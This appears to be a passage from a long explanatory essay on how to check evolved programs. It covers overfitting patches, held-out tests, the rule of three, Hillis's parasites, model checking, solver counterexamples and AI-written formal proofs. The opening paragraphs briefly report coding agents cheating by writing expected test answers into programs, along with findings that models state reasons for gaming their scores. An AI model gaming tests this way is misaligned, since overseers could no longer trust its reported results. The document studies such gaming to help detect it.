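A language model can do some of this reading. Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy, for example by writing the expected test answers into the program. A language model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating, and held-out tests added very little. These programs did not come from an evolutionary search, but the result should apply to other code that language models write. It is less clear whether it would apply to a large program tree produced by crossover.

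### What to keep

Debugging an evolved program often means investigating the search that produced it, which is possible only if somebody has kept the right records.

- **The random seed.** This is the starting number from which a computer generates its random choices. With the same seed, settings and software, a programmer can usually repeat a run exactly. Programs that run in parallel can finish in a different order and spoil the repetition.
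- **The evaluator.** The score depends on the exact version of the fitness function, the test data and the software underneath. Lange and colleagues identify their version of KernelBench by its commit, a code that picks out one saved state of a set of files.
- **The candidates.** Each one needs a record of its parents, its score and the order in which the computer ran it. In the GenProg experiment with the deleted files, this would show which program ran just before the perfect scores began.
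- **Later edits.** Otherwise nobody can tell which parts of the installed program came from the search.

A seed is not enough to reproduce a run of model-driven evolution, because a commercial language model may answer the same request differently the next time, or its owner may withdraw it. People also need to keep the requests and replies. The replies may include the model's reasons for a change. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of episodes in which models gamed their score included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. Such stated reasons are the closest thing this code has to a record of an author's intention, though they may not be the model's real reasons.

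Storage is rarely a good excuse for discarding candidates. The 260,000 or so programs from a successful binary-search run would take up 26 megabytes if they averaged 100 nodes at one byte each.

Sakana published about 30,000 candidate kernels, and other researchers have used them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares a newer system with Sakana's on 59 tasks. For each task, the researchers took the fastest kernel that Sakana had marked as correct and reviewed it for gaming. If they rejected it, they reviewed the next fastest, and continued until they accepted one or ran out. If Sakana had published only the winning kernels, they would have had no replacement for a rejected one. They also recorded that the two projects used different versions of PyTorch and the software beneath it, which could change the speed of the standard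 code and therefore the size of any speed-up.

### Debugging the fitness function

Many of these stories end with somebody correcting the score or the test and running the search again. This suggests that debugging has moved from the program to the fitness function. Dusan Misevic, one of the collection's lead authors, told Software Engineering Daily (2018) that evolution was "debugging our thinking process". In the book *Out of Control*, Hillis similarly proposes evolving software for flying aircraft alongside "parasites", small programs that try to make it crash. He would rather spend his time making better parasites than checking code, and he would trust the evolved software more than software he had written himself.

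There are good reasons to correct the fitness function rather than the evolved code, since the correction improves every later run instead of a single program. Lehman and colleagues report that in all the GenProg cases, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours eventually led to properly repaired programs.

*Out of Control* also contains the best-known objection. A student asked the biologist Stuart Kauffman how people who can evolve what they want can be sure they won't get what they don't want. Kauffman replied, "You can't." The book adds that people often don't know what they don't want, and that a list of everything unacceptable would be too long to use.

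William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own well-tested model to compute the score. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model to rule this out, but the next search found arrangements that broke another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

Besides scoring programs, researchers can exclude unwanted results by specifying what a program may do and blocking everything else. GenProg's candidate could delete the answer files because the computer it ran on gave it access to them. If the researchers had blocked that access, they would not have needed to anticipate deletion or any other way of tampering with the files.

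Kauffman's reply also has little force when people can state exactly what a correct answer is. A sorting program must return its numbers in order, and they must be the same numbers it received. An empty list passes only the first test, and no wrong output can pass both. People may still object to the program for other reasons, such as slowness, but they don't have to foresee every way it could sort incorrectly.

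NIST, the US standards agency, says that the scoring functions used to evaluate AI models must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming. Restrictions on files and memory help prevent gaming. Intent is harder to capture when the goal is a useful kernel. The softmax shortcut, for example, gave correct answers to a problem that wasn't worth solving. Kauffman is right about tasks like that, and somebody has to look at the results as well as the scores.

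Correcting the fitness function does not repair a faulty program that people are already using. Programmers still have to edit that program or replace it with a new one that they know less about.

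## What passing tests shows about an evolved program

If somebody writes a program and it then passes 20 tests, that is some evidence that it works, because it could easily have failed. Passing its 20 fitness cases is much weaker evidence that an evolved program works. The search favoured candidates that passed those cases, so it might well have returned one that was wrong on all other inputs.

A large search can reach a perfect score by luck. Suppose there are ten fitness cases, each with a yes-or-no answer, and every candidate guesses. One candidate in 1,024 will get all ten right. A successful binary-search run tried about 260,000 candidates, and if all of them had guessed, about 250 would have had perfect scores. With 20 cases, each guesser's chance falls to about one in a million, so probably none would have a perfect score. Real candidates inherit code from parents that did well, often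 on the same cases, so a search can fit more cases than this calculation suggests.

Fitness cases are better evidence when there are many of them and the right answers are hard to get by chance. In the array-search experiment, a perfect program had to get 5,049 searches right on arrays that had not been used to select its ancestors. Wolfson and colleagues still ran held-out tests, and they quote another researcher, Kinnear, as saying that if a program has infinitely many possible inputs, "no amount of testing can ever establish generality".

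### The rule of three

Held-out tests avoid the problem of selection because nobody used them to choose the program. If a program fails on a fraction p of all inputs, its chance of passing n randomly chosen tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 tests, this gives:

| Inputs on which the program fails | Chance of passing all 1,000 tests |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% |
| 0.3% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

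A program that fails on more than 0.3% of inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests. After 1,000 such tests without a failure, statisticians would therefore say they are 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. More generally, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent tests without a failure. If the failure rate is p, the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

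Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for such researchers, recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no cases doesn't show that a treatment is harmless. For software, a failure rate of 0.3% may be far too high. A program that runs a million times a day and fails on 0.1% of inputs will fail about 1,000 times daily, yet it has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests.

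The rule assumes that the tests resemble the program's actual use. The array-search programs that missed a single key in each array were right in 99.96% of the held-out searches. Such a program would pass all of 1,000 randomly chosen searches from that set about two times in three. But a program that misses the last key would fail every time if a company used it to look up the newest entry in a list sorted by date.

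The tests must also not be used to select the program. Suppose someone evolves 20 programs, each of which fails on 0.3% of inputs, and runs each on 1,000 tests. On average, one of the 20 will pass all of them. If she keeps that program because it passed, she has used the tests as fitness cases, and she needs new ones to find out how good it is.

### How often evolved programs fail new tests

In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification* (2017), Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues studied evolved solutions to 24 small programming problems, such as finding the smallest of four numbers, from a standard benchmark suite based on homework for beginners. The 100 runs for each problem produced a total of 899 programs that passed every fitness case. Only 65% of these also passed all the held-out tests.

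The results varied widely between problems. All eight programs for counting the odd numbers in a list passed the held-out tests, but all 14 programs for Super Anagrams, which asks whether one word contains all the letters of another, failed at least one. The easiest problems contributed up to 100 programs each and the hardest only one or two, so the 65% figure mostly describes the easier ones.

The poor result on Super Anagrams may be due partly to its yes-or-no answer. *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf, 2021) reviews 54 papers that used the benchmark suite. It reports that evolved programs often fail new tests on some problems with few possible outputs, which is consistent with the calculation about guessers.

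They found that this was especially common with *lexicase selection*, the method behind all 899 programs. To choose a parent, the computer puts the fitness cases in random order and keeps only the programs with the lowest error on the first case. It repeats this with each following case until one program remains or it runs out of cases. A program can therefore become a parent by doing very well on a few particular cases. An ordinary score combines all the cases into one number, so it doesn't show which cases a program got right. Sobania and colleagues think this makes it harder to fit individual cases. But they don't recommend giving up lexicase selection, because on average it still finds the most correct programs.

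### Shorter programs do better

Helmuth and colleagues then shortened the 899 programs automatically. Their software deletes a few randomly chosen pieces of a program and reruns it on the fitness cases. If the errors are exactly the same, it keeps the shorter version; otherwise it restores the pieces. It does this 10,000 times. The researchers tried five variants of the method, which gave similar results, and ran each 100 times on every program. Most programs shrank to half their size or less.

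Among programs that had failed held-out tests, 34% of the shortened versions passed every test. Shortening a program that had already passed made it fail only about 1% of the time. Overall, the pass rate rose from 65% to 76%.

Deleting surplus code can correct a program by accident, as it would with the faulty version of x² + x + 1, even though the software doing the deleting used only the old fitness cases. There are also far fewer short programs than long ones, so a short program is less likely to fit all the cases by coincidence. Most of the corrected programs had shrunk to fewer than about 25 instructions and blocks.

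The opposite risk is that simplification deletes code needed for rare inputs. Judging by the 1% figure, this risk seems small on simple problems, but one variant of the method broke one of the six programs for the Double Letters problem in 63 of 100 attempts.

### Evolved repairs

The best-known studies of programs that pass their tests and are still wrong concern GenProg, the system that evolves repairs for software written by people. Its developers had reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in large programs such as the PHP and Python interpreters. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the 414 patches behind this claim. (A patch is a set of changes to a program.)

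They first reran the tests that GenProg had used to accept the patches. Only 110 patches gave the right output on all of them. GenProg had accepted many of the others because the test scripts were weak. For libtiff, an image-file library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. The PHP test script was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch that broke PHP badly enough could crash the script, and GenProg could count the crash as a pass.

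Of the 110 patches that did pass the tests, five were correct, and these fixed two of the 105 defects. The researchers found that 104 of the 110 were each equivalent to a single change that removed part of what the program did, for example by deleting a block of code or leaving a function early. Typically, one test triggered a fault in a feature and no other test required that feature to work, so removing it was enough to pass. Some patches left programs unable to do ordinary jobs such as decompressing files. A patch for libtiff deleted an incorrect safety check instead of correcting it, reopening a known security hole that could let an attacker run code on the user's computer.

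Because so many of the patches only removed functionality, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a simpler system that can only remove functionality, and expected it to work at least as well. Kali found test-passing patches for 27 defects and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct repairs. The researchers corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and repeated the runs that had produced them. GenProg found 13 new patches, all wrong. After the researchers added two more tests to rule these out, it found none. GenProg may have been unable to express the right repairs, its score may have given the search too little guidance, or both. Most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so a candidate either passed that test or scored no better than the original. These results qualify the more encouraging stories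 that Lehman and colleagues collected, in which GenProg eventually produced proper repairs after researchers corrected the fitness function.

Reading the patches may not have helped much either. In an earlier study, developers who worked with some of GenProg's patches found them at least as easy to maintain as human-written ones. Qi and colleagues point out that this is less surprising if most of the patches only delete something. They found no indication of whether any of the developers had noticed that the patches were wrong.

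Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the same problem under more controlled conditions in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also published in 2015. They collected 998 faulty versions of six short programs that students had written for a first-year course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one set from the task description. Software generated most of the other set so that its tests together ran every branch of a correct solution.

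Smith and colleagues gave GenProg the instructor's tests and held back the others. It patched about 60% of the 778 programs that failed some of the instructor's tests. Each patched program had to pass all the tests it was evolved on, but the median one passed only 75% of the held-out tests. For programs that had already passed most tests before the repair, GenProg was about as likely to break something as to fix it. Patches based on only some of the instructor's tests, or on the generated tests, did worse.

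Shortening the patches did not help, unlike in Helmuth and colleagues' experiment. This may be because a repair that wrongly removes a feature is already short, and further deletion will not restore the feature.

The students' own corrections also often passed the instructor's tests but failed the others, and GenProg did no worse than the students. The students could submit as often as they liked, but they learned only how many tests they had passed. So they too were working towards a score, although they could also read the assignment description and think about what it meant.

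### Automated repair in 2026

Qi and colleagues concluded that repair systems needed more information than a set of tests. Prophet, which learned from people's repairs to other programs, had already produced correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects. Language models take this approach much further, since they learn from enormous amounts of human code and can also use a description of what a program should do. They can make many repairs that GenProg could not.

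A patch overfits when it passes the tests but doesn't do what it was meant to do. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026), a paper presented at a software engineering conference in April, describes this as one of the field's most persistent challenges. It argues that overfitting is unavoidable without a full specification, because tests only partly define what is correct. The paper is right that passing tests can't guarantee a correct patch, but it doesn't establish how often a good repair system produces patches that overfit, and that rate can keep falling.

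### Test cases that evolve

If the fitness cases are too weak, one remedy is to make them harder as the programs improve. Hillis tried this in his 1990 experiment with sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares two numbers and swaps them if they are out of order. Hillis wanted a network that sorted 16 numbers in as few comparisons as possible. In 1962, Bose and Nelson found a network with 65 comparisons and conjectured that this was the minimum. Others reduced the number to 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969. Later in 1969, Green reached 60, which was still the record when Hillis ran his experiment.

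Hillis used a computer with 65,536 processors and a population of 65,536 networks, arranged on a grid so that each one mated with a near neighbour. The networks began with a pattern of 32 comparisons that most of the best known networks shared, and the rest was random. Every network carried two versions of its instructions. The network made one comparison where the versions agreed and both where they differed. It could therefore have 60 to 120 comparisons, with fewer as its two versions grew more alike.

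A network's score was the proportion of randomly sampled lists it sorted correctly. In each generation, the higher-scoring half of the population became parents. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network needed 65 comparisons, no better than the result from 1962.

Hillis found that once a reasonably good network had spread, almost any change made it worse, so progress stopped. He also found that after the first few generations, nearly all the networks could sort most of the test lists, so the lists did little to separate better networks from worse ones.

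He then evolved the tests as well. A second population, which he called parasites, occupied the same grid. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, scored by how many of them the network at its position failed to sort. The network's score depended on the same lists. If networks with a particular fault became common, lists that exposed the fault became common too, and those networks lost their advantage before they could spread across the whole grid.

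With parasites, the best network needed 61 comparisons, one more than Green's. The runs no longer got stuck, even after tens of thousands of generations. They were also faster, because a few difficult lists were enough to test each network.

The method can go wrong if one side becomes too strong. For example, if every network fails every test, they all get the same score, and selection can't favor the better ones. Researchers call this *disengagement*. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) describes a way to reduce it by making the parasites less harmful, with promising results on sorting networks.

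Passing tests that have evolved to expose faults is better evidence than passing the same number of easy ones. However, the rule of three doesn't apply, because these tests are not a random sample of the inputs the program will receive in use. Passing the latest parasites may also be weak evidence that a program would pass earlier ones. Once the networks can sort a certain kind of list, parasites containing such lists score badly and disappear, and a later network might have the old fault again. A researcher can guard against this by saving the old parasites and running the final program on all of them. Hillis had a better option because a sorting network with 16 inputs is small enough to test completely, but few useful programs are that small.

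### Would you fly on it?

*Out of Control* applies the same idea to aeroplanes, with a proposal to evolve flight software alongside parasites. Hillis argues that such programs, which may run to millions of lines, are too long for people to test thoroughly. The book gives the example of the American telephone network, where three faulty lines out of about two million caused widespread failures in the summer of 1990. Hillis says that software that has survived thousands of parasites "has been tested ruthlessly", so he would rather fly on a plane running it than on one running software he had written himself.

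The argument also depends on severe testing being a better reason for trust than a programmer's knowledge of his own code. This is plausible because a programmer who overlooks a situation when writing the code will probably forget to test it too.

A more serious difficulty is that parasites can only create conditions that the simulation includes. They might find a combination of gusts that makes the plane stall, but they will never produce ice on the sensors if nobody has modelled it. A mistake in the simulation can also reward dangerous software. Feldt's evolved aircraft brakes looked nearly perfect because the simulator recorded enormous forces as zero.

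Testing also takes too long to show that failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a requirement that software fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that the software met the requirement would take three times as much testing, with no failures.

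Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, were thinking of tests under real operating conditions. Simulated flights cost much less money, and a million simulated planes flying at ten times normal speed would cover ten billion hours in about six weeks. But they would measure the failure rate in the simulation, which is only as good as its model of ice, sensors and everything else that affects a flight.

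Parasites could find some rare failures much sooner than random tests would. If a gust nearly crashes the plane and the parasite's score reflects this, selection can lead to a slightly worse gust that does crash it. This doesn't work for a fault that appears only when some counter reaches one exact value, because a test that nearly triggers the fault scores the same as any other safe flight. The parasites would then have the same trouble GenProg had with programs that failed a single test.

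Tests can also miss failures that develop slowly. Some of the patches that Qi and colleagues examined "fixed" a memory error by deleting the code that released memory after use. Such a program passes its tests but may use more and more memory until it runs out, perhaps weeks later, so a ten-hour simulated flight might never reveal the problem. Thompson and Layzell addressed a similar worry about their evolved circuit by analysing how it reset itself, and learned more than they could have from a longer test.

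Hillis's best defense is that most of these objections also apply to software written by people. Butler and Finelli's calculation applies equally to evolved and hand-written code, and engineers also rely on imperfect simulations. Hillis claims only that the evolved software would be safer than software he had written himself, which may well be true.

Airlines don't have to choose between those two, though. Engineers can state what flight software must do, divide it into parts they understand, and have other people review it. This gives them evidence about situations that no test has covered. They would lose much of that evidence with the program that *Out of Control* imagines, an "indecipherable spaghetti" that nobody understands but that "will work flawlessly". Hillis's experiment can't support that prediction, because it involved 16 numbers and an exact definition of the right answer, while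 a plane has to cope with weather and equipment failures that nobody can list in full.

Parasites can also attack software that people have written. Hillis would have to correct by hand any faults they found, whereas evolution would favour programs without those faults, so evolving the software might save a great deal of work. But if we trust an evolved program because it survived the parasites, then a program that engineers had designed and reviewed, and that had survived the same parasites, would be safer to fly on.

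## Proving an evolved program correct without understanding it

A person can prove that one of Hillis's evolved sorting networks is correct without knowing why it works. Sixteen different numbers can arrive in 16!, or about 2 × 10¹³, different orders, and a computer that tried a million of them a second would need about eight months. But 65,536 tests are enough, because a network that sorts every 16-item list of zeros and ones will sort any 16 numbers. This theorem is called the *zero-one principle*.

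The proof in lecture notes from the University of Illinois starts by replacing every number in the network's input using a rule that never reverses the order of two numbers, such as "everything up to 5 becomes 0 and everything above 5 becomes 1". The network's new output is then its old output with the same replacements. This holds for a single comparison, because the smaller of two numbers never becomes the larger, and so it holds for any sequence of comparisons.

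Suppose that a network fails on some list, so that a number b comes after a larger number in its output. If every number up to b is replaced with 0 and every number above b with 1, the output has a 1 before a 0, so the network also fails on a list of zeros and ones. A network that sorts all lists of zeros and ones therefore sorts every list.

For example, a network with three inputs might compare places 1 and 2, then places 2 and 3, and stop. It turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3, with the 2 before the 1. Replacing 1 with 0 and the larger numbers with 1 gives the input 1, 1, 0, which the network turns into 1, 0, 1.

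With 16 inputs there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, lists of zeros and ones. Seventeen of them are already in order, and the network doesn't change those, so they need no testing. The test must include every other list, because for each one some network sorts all the rest but fails on that one. Such a network would pass all of 1,000 tests chosen at random from the full set more than 98% of the time. Running every list through a network of 61 comparisons takes about four million comparisons, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

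This is a complete *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a program meets its *specification*, a separate statement of what the program must do. Nobody has to look at the 61 comparisons, and the proof doesn't explain why they are enough. The network is therefore a counterexample to Matthias's inference that people who don't know the code can't check it.

Most programs have too many cases to try them all. For these, researchers have connected evolution to tools that reason about many inputs or situations at once.

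### A model checker as the fitness function

A *model checker* explores every state that a small system can reach to determine whether a given property always holds. In 2007 Colin Johnson used one to score candidates while evolving a vending machine controller. *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking* (Katz and Peled, 2014) describes a more ambitious system and applies it to mutual exclusion, in which two processes share something that only one may use at a time, such as a printer. The system had to evolve the code that both processes run before and after using the shared resource.

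The specification could not consist only of the rule that both processes must never use the printer at once, because a program that waits forever obeys that rule perfectly. Katz and Peled therefore also required that a process get in if the other isn't interested, that neither process wait forever, and that each always finish its exit code. A run went like this:

1. The computer generated 150 random programs out of assignments, conditions, loops and a few bits of shared memory.
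2. The model checker gave each program one of four grades on each property. The lowest meant that no possible execution satisfied the property, and the next that some did. The third meant that an execution could fail only by passing up a way to succeed infinitely often. The highest meant that every execution satisfied the property.
3. The grades made up the score, minus a small charge for length. A program earned nothing for letting processes in unless it also kept them apart.
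4. The computer picked five programs at random, made mutated copies, scored the copies, and chose five of the old and new programs to put back, favouring better scores. It did not use crossover.
5. The run ended when a program had the highest grade on every property, or after 2,000 rounds.

An ordinary model checker answers only yes or no, and nearly all random programs would get a no. The intermediate grades gave selection something to work with. Many runs first arrived at a program like this one, where `me` and `other` are the numbers of the two processes, 0 and 1:

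```
A[me] = 1
while A[other] == 1:
    while A[0] != other:
        A[me] = 0
    A[me] = 1
# use the printer here
A[me] = 0
```

A process sets `A[me]` to 1 to announce that it wants the printer. The inner loop oddly compares process 0's announcement with a process number. As a result, process 1 steps back whenever both want the printer, and process 0 never steps back. The program, which scored 94.34, never lets both use the printer at the same time, but process 1 may wait forever.

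A mutation then added the line `A[2] = me` to the exit code, which records the process that used the printer last. This slightly lowered the score because it made the program longer. Another mutation changed the inner condition to `A[2] == me`, so that the process that used the printer last steps back. The new program satisfied every property, scored 96.70 and resembled Dekker's algorithm, a classic solution to the problem. The model checker had covered every possible interleaving of the two processes' steps, including orders that a tester might never have produced.

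These programs are less than ten lines long, and Katz and Peled give no success rates. Their method also requires a fixed, finite system. No procedure can decide in general whether a program works for every number of processes, so when the number could vary, they checked many particular sizes and accepted programs that passed, which they describe as generalised testing. In one project, they evolved arrangements of processes until one arrangement exposed an error in a published communication protocol. They then evolved a correction, which changed a single condition. They had strong evidence that the corrected protocol worked, but no proof.

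### Counterexamples as new fitness cases

Katz and Peled also tried replacing the model checker with Z3, a *solver* from Microsoft. A solver takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or shows that there are none. To check a program without loops, their software translated it into a formula and used Z3 to search for an allowed input that made the program give a wrong output. If there was no such input, the program was correct; otherwise, the system kept the input as a fitness case for later candidates.

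One task was to calculate the average of two whole numbers, rounded down. This is harder than it sounds because a computer stores numbers in a fixed number of binary digits. With eight digits the largest possible number is 255, and a sum of 300 comes out as 44. Here is how three of the evolved programs handle two pairs of inputs, chosen for illustration:

| Program | 200 and 100 (correct answer 150) | 3 and 5 (correct answer 4) |
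|---|---|---|
| Add, then halve | 22 | 4 |
| Halve each, then add | 150 | 3 |
| The final program | 150 | 4 |

The search first produced the obvious program, which adds the numbers and halves the result. Z3 refuted it with a pair of large numbers. The next program halved each number before adding, and Z3 found that it failed when both inputs were odd. The program after that was:

```
R = X and Y
T = X xor Y
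T = T >> 1
R = R + T
```

Z3 proved the program correct for every input by showing that no counterexample exists. This proof doesn't depend on anyone understanding why the program works, though the reason can be explained. `and` keeps the binary 1s that both numbers have in the same position, and `xor` keeps those that only one of them has. The sum of the two numbers is twice the shared part plus the unshared part, so their average is the shared part plus half the unshared part, which the program computes with `>> 1`.

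A computer could try all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers. But 64-bit numbers form about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs, so the computer has to prove the program correct for all of them without trying each one. Katz and Peled write that their solver could easily check such programs even with 128-bit numbers.

In 2017, Krzysztof Krawiec, Iwo Błądek and Jerry Swan developed this idea into counterexample-driven genetic programming. The counterexamples serve the same purpose as Hillis's parasites, but parasites can miss a fault, while a solver that finishes its search either finds one or proves that there is none.

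### Proving that a change makes no difference

Often people have a program they trust and want a faster one that does the same thing. The trusted program can then be the specification, much as source code is for a compiler. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, a system that uses this approach to search for faster sequences of processor instructions. STOKE makes random changes to a single program, without a population or crossover. It usually keeps changes that improve the score, but sometimes accepts a worse program to avoid getting stuck.

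STOKE has to do most of its checking with tests, because it could run nearly 500,000 tests a second but complete fewer than 100 proofs. By default, it runs each candidate on 32 inputs and counts how many bits of the output differ from the original program's. It uses a solver only when no bits differ, to try to prove that the two programs always agree. If the solver finds a counterexample, STOKE adds it to the tests.

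In the best-known result, STOKE took 116 lines of unoptimised code for a multiplication routine used in cryptography and returned 11 instructions. These ran 1.6 times as fast as the output of a standard compiler at its highest setting, and slightly faster than experts' handwritten code. The compiler's version did four multiplications and combined the results, while STOKE's used a processor instruction that did the job in one multiplication. No series of small improvements leads from one version to the other, so STOKE started with random instructions and searched first for any correct program, and only then for a faster one.

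On a standard set of 25 short programs, STOKE's search from random instructions failed for three. One of them rounds a number up to the next power of two. The right answer has a single 1 among its binary digits, so a program that always returns zero gets all but one digit right and looks almost correct. When STOKE started from the original versions of these three programs instead, it produced code about as fast as the compilers'.

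STOKE can't optimise a loop as a whole. When Schkufza and colleagues gave it a loop that doubled every number in a list, it could improve only the instructions inside it, and the resulting code was slower than the compiler's. Later superoptimisers handle other kinds of instructions, but according to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026), they generally still work on fixed fragments of programs.

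A program proved equivalent to the original also has the original's mistakes. If STOKE had started from the averaging program that overflows, its optimized version would have had to reproduce every overflow.

Equivalence checking suits hardware well, because digital circuits are finite and engineers usually have a reference design. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) covers some systems in which a language model writes a circuit description and a checker compares it with the reference. The system accepts the circuit if the checker returns a proof and revises it if the checker returns a counterexample. In a related approach, the language model writes the proof. In a pilot described in *CktFormalizer* (2026), models completed machine-checked proofs for 19 of 30 circuits.

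Not every project that evolves circuits requires a proof. *POET* (2026) presents an evolutionary search for circuits that use less power, and checks the circuits by simulating them on a set of test inputs. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), an evolved change to one of Google's chips had to pass "robust verification methods", but the announcement does not specify whether these included a proof of equivalence.

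### Proofs for larger programs

Most useful programs have loops, and proving something about a loop usually requires an *invariant*, a statement that remains true after every pass. For the 14-node binary search, the invariant would be roughly that `INDEX` equals `M1` and that the key, if present, lies in the stretch still to be searched. This is also the core of any explanation of why the program works. Proving such a program correct, unlike checking a sorting network, therefore requires someone or something to find at least part of an explanation. Until recently an expert had to do this, but now a language model can, and people don't have to read the result.

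In *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) tested how well this works on existing programs. They collected 159 programs written in Rust, wrote a specification for each, and asked AI agents to prove that the programs met them. An agent succeeded if Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs, accepted its proof. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 73% of the programs, including 89% of the shorter ones (averaging 87 lines) and half of the longer ones (averaging 289 lines). An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded on 3.8% of all the programs.

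The largest tenth of the theorems in Opus 5.5's proofs contained nearly half of all the proof steps, and most of these theorems dealt with loops, recursion or invariants. The programs implemented known algorithms, so the agents could draw on existing explanations of why these worked. The agents might do worse on an evolved program that works for reasons nobody knows. If an agent gives up, nobody learns whether the program is wrong or just hard to prove correct, whereas a counterexample would show that it is wrong.

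Writing the program and the proof together can be easier, because a model can choose code that is simple to reason about. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models only specifications. The models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny (a language in which a solver does much of the proving), 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

Some recent proofs run to millions of lines. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal, down to its machine instructions. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает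 технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a news report in Russian, puts those proofs at about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions.

Compiled code is a promising precedent for evolved code, since it also lacks comments and meaningful names. But the libraries' proofs only rule out crashes and memory errors, for inputs of up to 64 megabytes. They don't show that a library produces correct results, so the evolved sorting program that always returned an empty list would meet such a specification.

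### What the specification leaves out

A proof shows that a program meets its specification in every case the specification covers, including cases nobody tested, but the specification may still differ from what people want. An evolutionary search that uses proofs as its score would still favour any program that easily satisfies the specification, including programs nobody had in mind. Bursuc and colleagues checked a sample of their specifications and found a few that a trivial program could meet.

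So people have to read the specification, which can be a lot of work. In Li and Wang's collection, the specifications averaged 87 lines and the Rust programs 171. A short specification can also be wrong in a way that is easy to miss. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, because its natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

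A mistake that makes the statement false would come to light, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than people think is worse. Xena estimates that for about 38 of 290 mathematical results that OpenAI published with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so.

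Some specifications describe an idealised machine. Li and Wang replaced the computer's decimal arithmetic with exact arithmetic, so their proofs don't cover rounding errors. They also replaced many of the computer's whole numbers with whole numbers of unlimited size. With unlimited numbers, the averaging program that adds and then halves is correct, and Z3's first counterexample no longer applies.

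Other specifications cover only the output. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) imagines an AI rewriting a library for secure internet connections. The new code passes every test, but its running time depends on the secret key, so an attacker who measures it could learn something about the key. A proof that the code returns the right results would not reveal this leak either. Somebody would have to include timing in the specification, and the same goes for memory use and power consumption.

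de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, gives a real example of a specification, for a compression program called lean-zip that AI agents wrote and proved correct. The theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This is clearly what matters most, but a program that left the data exactly as it was would also satisfy it. Users would have to find out how well lean-zip compresses by measuring it.

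Language models can also write specifications. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system that wrote them for three existing programs, proved over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. This is a good way to find bugs, since people can confirm each one, but it is a weaker basis for trusting the rest of the code, because somebody has to judge whether the theorems include the ones that matter.

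For many tasks, nobody can write a complete specification. There is no formula for a correct diagnosis of lung cancer, and nobody can list all the weather a plane might meet. People can still prove some properties, for example that a program always finishes running or never applies the brakes above a certain force. For everything else, they must rely on tests and judgement.

### The dispute over program proof

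Computer scientists argued about the value of such proofs long before AI wrote any. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis pointed out that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it and use the result. They expected that nobody would read proofs about programs, because these are long and dull, and that errors would therefore survive.

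They were right that nobody would read the proofs, as the 180 million lines illustrate. The usual reply is that a computer can check every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small checking program will reject any invalid proof. People then need to trust only the checker. Lean's checker has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through. However, a presentation by Lean (2026) lists several independently written checkers, and a disagreement between them would reveal an error in one.

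This is a good answer for the proof, but it doesn't cover the specification, because a machine can't compare the specification with what people had in mind. The specification still needs the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described, and people can more realistically discuss 87 lines than 600,000.

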